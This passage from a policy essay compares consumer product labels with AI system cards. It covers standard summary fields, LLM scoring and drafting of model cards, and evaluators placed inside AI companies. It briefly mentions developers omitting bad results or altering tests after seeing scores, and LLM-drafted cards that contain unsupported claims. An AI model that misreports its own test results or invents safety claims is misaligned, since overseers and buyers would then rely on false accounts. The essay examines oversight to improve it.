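| Feature | Product evidence | AI counterpart | Pressure it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsion | No opting out in Chile; Danone and Migros left Nutri-Score | Legal duties to publish in the EU, California and New York | Companies leaving one at a time |
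| Shared test | Common procedures for Energy Star; faulty test for EU vacuum cleaners | The same tests at the same settings | Results that nobody can compare |
| Planned reset | EU return to A–G; Energy Star reviews, now stalled | A dated list of tests, replaced when scores bunch at the top | Crowding in the top class |
| Checks by others | Outside certification of Energy Star since 2011 | Evaluators inside AI companies | False or flattering claims |
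| Public registry | About two million models in the EU registry | Machine-readable cards in one database | Missing and scattered documents |
| Use beyond the shopper | Federal purchasing, mortgages and building rules tied to Energy Star | Purchasing rules that require a completed card | Indifferent readers and hostile governments |
| Low cost per product | About 11 federal cents per Energy Star product; months per Tesco footprint | Cards drafted by language models | Workload |

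### A short summary above the long report

A simple reform would be to start every system card with a one- or two-page summary that has the same fields for every developer. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, propose 20 to 30 fields, including a model's intended uses, the exact names of its main tests, the types of training data and its known areas of risk. The long report would follow for specialists.

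Their survey shows why the fields need fixed names. They found 947 different section titles in the documents for five leading models and 100 model cards on Hugging Face. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 titles, and even the licence appeared under eight.

Chae and colleagues propose a template for open models, which anyone can download and modify. Its fields cover a model's "heritage" (the other models and artificial data that shaped it), the source of its safety training, and its safety test results. They complain that many current cards contain only a warning that a model may produce harmful content, with no details of when it did so or how anyone tested it.

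Mamirov and colleagues also built a scoring system. For each section, it searches the web for a developer's documentation. Three language models classify the information as detailed, only mentioned or absent, and the system uses the majority's answer. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3 in total.

Safety tests and critical risks make up 45% of Mamirov and colleagues' score. In the 2025 Transparency Index, capabilities, risks and safeguards together accounted for only 14 of 100 points. The choice of weights greatly affects the results. Mamirov and colleagues put xAI and Meta at around 80%, among the best providers, while in the index xAI scored 14 out of 100 and Meta 31. The two projects may also have assessed different versions of the models, and the index included many more questions about data and use. A company could honestly advertise whichever score suited it, so a common template would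 not settle which developer is the most open.

The scoring system is more useful for finding gaps. Each of the 50 models could lose up to four points for missing information about deceptive behaviour, and together they lost 148 of a possible 200 points, or 74%. That percentage doesn't depend on how important anyone thinks deception is compared with energy use.

Developers would also need a reason to fill in the form. Of the 500 popular models that Chae and colleagues examined, 85% had an explicit licence, but only 21.2% referred to an acceptable use policy, which sets out what users may not do with the model. The most likely explanation is that a company can't safely build a product on a model without knowing its licence, so developers lose users if they omit it, but apparently not if they leave a safety field blank.

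A purchasing rule could give the safety fields the same force. If a government bought only models with a completed summary, as American agencies buy only certified appliances, a developer that left a field blank would lose the sale. Public buyers and their suppliers would also have a reason to defend the summary if a later government wanted to scrap it. The rule would work only if the form asked for specific information, because a developer could satisfy a vague form with vague answers.

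### Cards that software reads and writes

Mamirov and colleagues want developers to publish the main fields in JSON, a text format that software can read. Anyone could then collect the files and build a comparison site, and a buyer's software could flag a missing test. Covering the few important models should cost far less than the EU's appliance registry.

Language models can already read a 200-page system card in moments, and the scoring system shows how cheaply they can do it, which weakens the case for a special format. But they can't extract a result the developer left out or convert a score from one reasoning setting to another. The agreement on what to report therefore matters more than the file format.

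Providing a standard format doesn't ensure that people fill it in. Model cards on Hugging Face can begin with a block of machine-readable data, but Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) found in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* that some cards don't clearly name the model that theirs was made from.

Language models could also do some of the writing. Hugging Face listed about 944,000 models when Toma and colleagues collected their sample. If half had no card and each card took 40 minutes, as it did for the Hugging Face employee in the download study, one person working 1,800 hours a year would need about 175 years to write the missing ones. The need is limited, though, because 993 of the 1,000 most popular models already had cards.

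Toma and colleagues first tested whether a language model could rearrange 48 existing cards into a standard template. For the median card, 4.5% of the separate pieces of information went missing, and only 1.9% of sections contained misplaced content.

They then had a language model write cards for the same 48 models from scratch, using material such as research papers and configuration files. Of these cards, 54% were entirely correct. The rest typically had an error in one section, often because the cited source didn't support the claim or because the claim was speculative. The language model was also less consistent on caveats and recommendations, which a cautious buyer would probably read first.

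The sample makes the method look better than it is. All 48 models were popular and had cards of at least 1,000 words, and the quality of the result depended most on the model's research paper. Obscure models with no card often have no paper either. However, the tests that rearranged the cards used a language model from early 2025, and current language models would probably make fewer mistakes.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaGAI*, built a larger test with 2,541 cases, in which a language model must write a card from a research paper alone. They found a trade-off between completeness and faithfulness to the source, so a model that tries to fill every field is more likely to include claims the paper doesn't support. In a safety document, a blank field is better than an invented answer, because a buyer can see that the information is missing and ask for it.

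Judging the drafts is hard too. When two experts rated a sample of the reference cards from one to five, both rated edited cards about 0.7 points higher than raw drafts. But one expert rated the edited cards about 0.6 to 0.8 points higher than the other did, so a developer that relied on a single reviewer could easily think a card was good when the reviewer was just generous.

Automatic drafting helps with the kind of workload that led Tesco to abandon its labels, but writing is only part of the work on a system card. Staff still have to run the safety tests and decide what the results mean. A language model can't supply error rates by age or race if nobody measured them. If a developer asked its own model to write that model's safety chapter, someone else would need to check the draft against the test records.

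### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six staff of the evaluation group METR access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners regulators place in large banks. Anthropic can't veto the METR staff's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

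OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a non-profit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies how models work internally) as assessors. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay a report.

An evaluator inside the company could check things that a reader of the system card can't, such as whether the developer left out a bad result or changed a test after seeing the score. It could also have more time than the 18 days SecureBio had for GPT-6.2 Astra.

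The arrangement is weaker than the comparison with bank examiners suggests. American law gives examiners their powers and a bank can't ask them to leave, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, would give government evaluators a legal right to be there. Until a law like it passes, the arrangement has the same weakness as any voluntary label, and a company under pressure might reduce access just as the findings get worse.

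So far the two announcements cover only two developers, so customers can't compare their reports with similar ones from the rest of the industry. METR works with both companies, which could help because it might describe their safeguards in the same terms. But if METR ran short of staff or lost a government's trust, as UL Solutions did, both companies would lose an evaluator at once. OpenAI reduces that risk by using four organisations, although they have different specialities and couldn't easily replace one another.

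The right to delay a report also matters. If a company replaces its models as quickly as SpaceXAI replaced Grok 4.5, a report published a month late describes a model that customers are about to replace.

### How a model differs from a refrigerator

A connected camera becomes less secure as attackers find new flaws, whereas a refrigerator normally keeps the energy class it had when it left the factory. The FCC therefore has to decide how often makers must renew the Cyber Trust Mark. *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026) reports that a committee of interested parties recommended five years and that the FCC's security bureau prefers three. An AI developer that released a new model every five weeks would release about 31 in one three-year renewal period.

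A label for AI would therefore have to expire with each version. Mamirov and colleagues found that developers rarely update their documentation after a major change, and many use version numbers inconsistently. Someone would also need to decide which changes are large enough to require a new label. California's SB 53 requires a new report after a substantial modification, so a developer in a hurry will be tempted to call a modification minor. The problem is worse with open models, because a customer can retrain one over a weekend and the original developer may never know.

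Energy labels also have a unit that everyone accepts, the kilowatt-hour, but AI risks have no such unit. Suppose model A gives harmful answers to 1% of requests about self-harm and 5% of requests about hacking, while the rates for model B are 4% and 1%. If a grading formula counts self-harm double, A gets 7 points and B gets 9, so A looks safer. If it counts hacking double, A gets 11 and B gets 6, so B looks safer.

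A school and a bank could reasonably want different formulas for combining an AI system's risks into one grade. Nutri-Score also combines unlike things, such as sugar and salt, but its designers could rely on decades of research linking diet to disease, and Italy's cheese producers still objected. Nobody has comparable evidence on how much harm results when a model fails to refuse a harmful request. A summary for AI would do better to show each risk separately. Shoppers in the French supermarket trial found separate ratings much harder to use than a single grade, but a company's security team has more time to read than a shopper does.

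Some of the evidence behind an AI label, unlike a dishwasher's test report, is also dangerous to publish. For example, the exact prompts that made a model help with a biological weapon would be useful to an attacker. If developers show such material only to an evaluator or regulator, readers have to trust whoever has seen it. An evaluator's right to publish its findings without the developer's permission therefore matters more for these tests than for the rest of the card.
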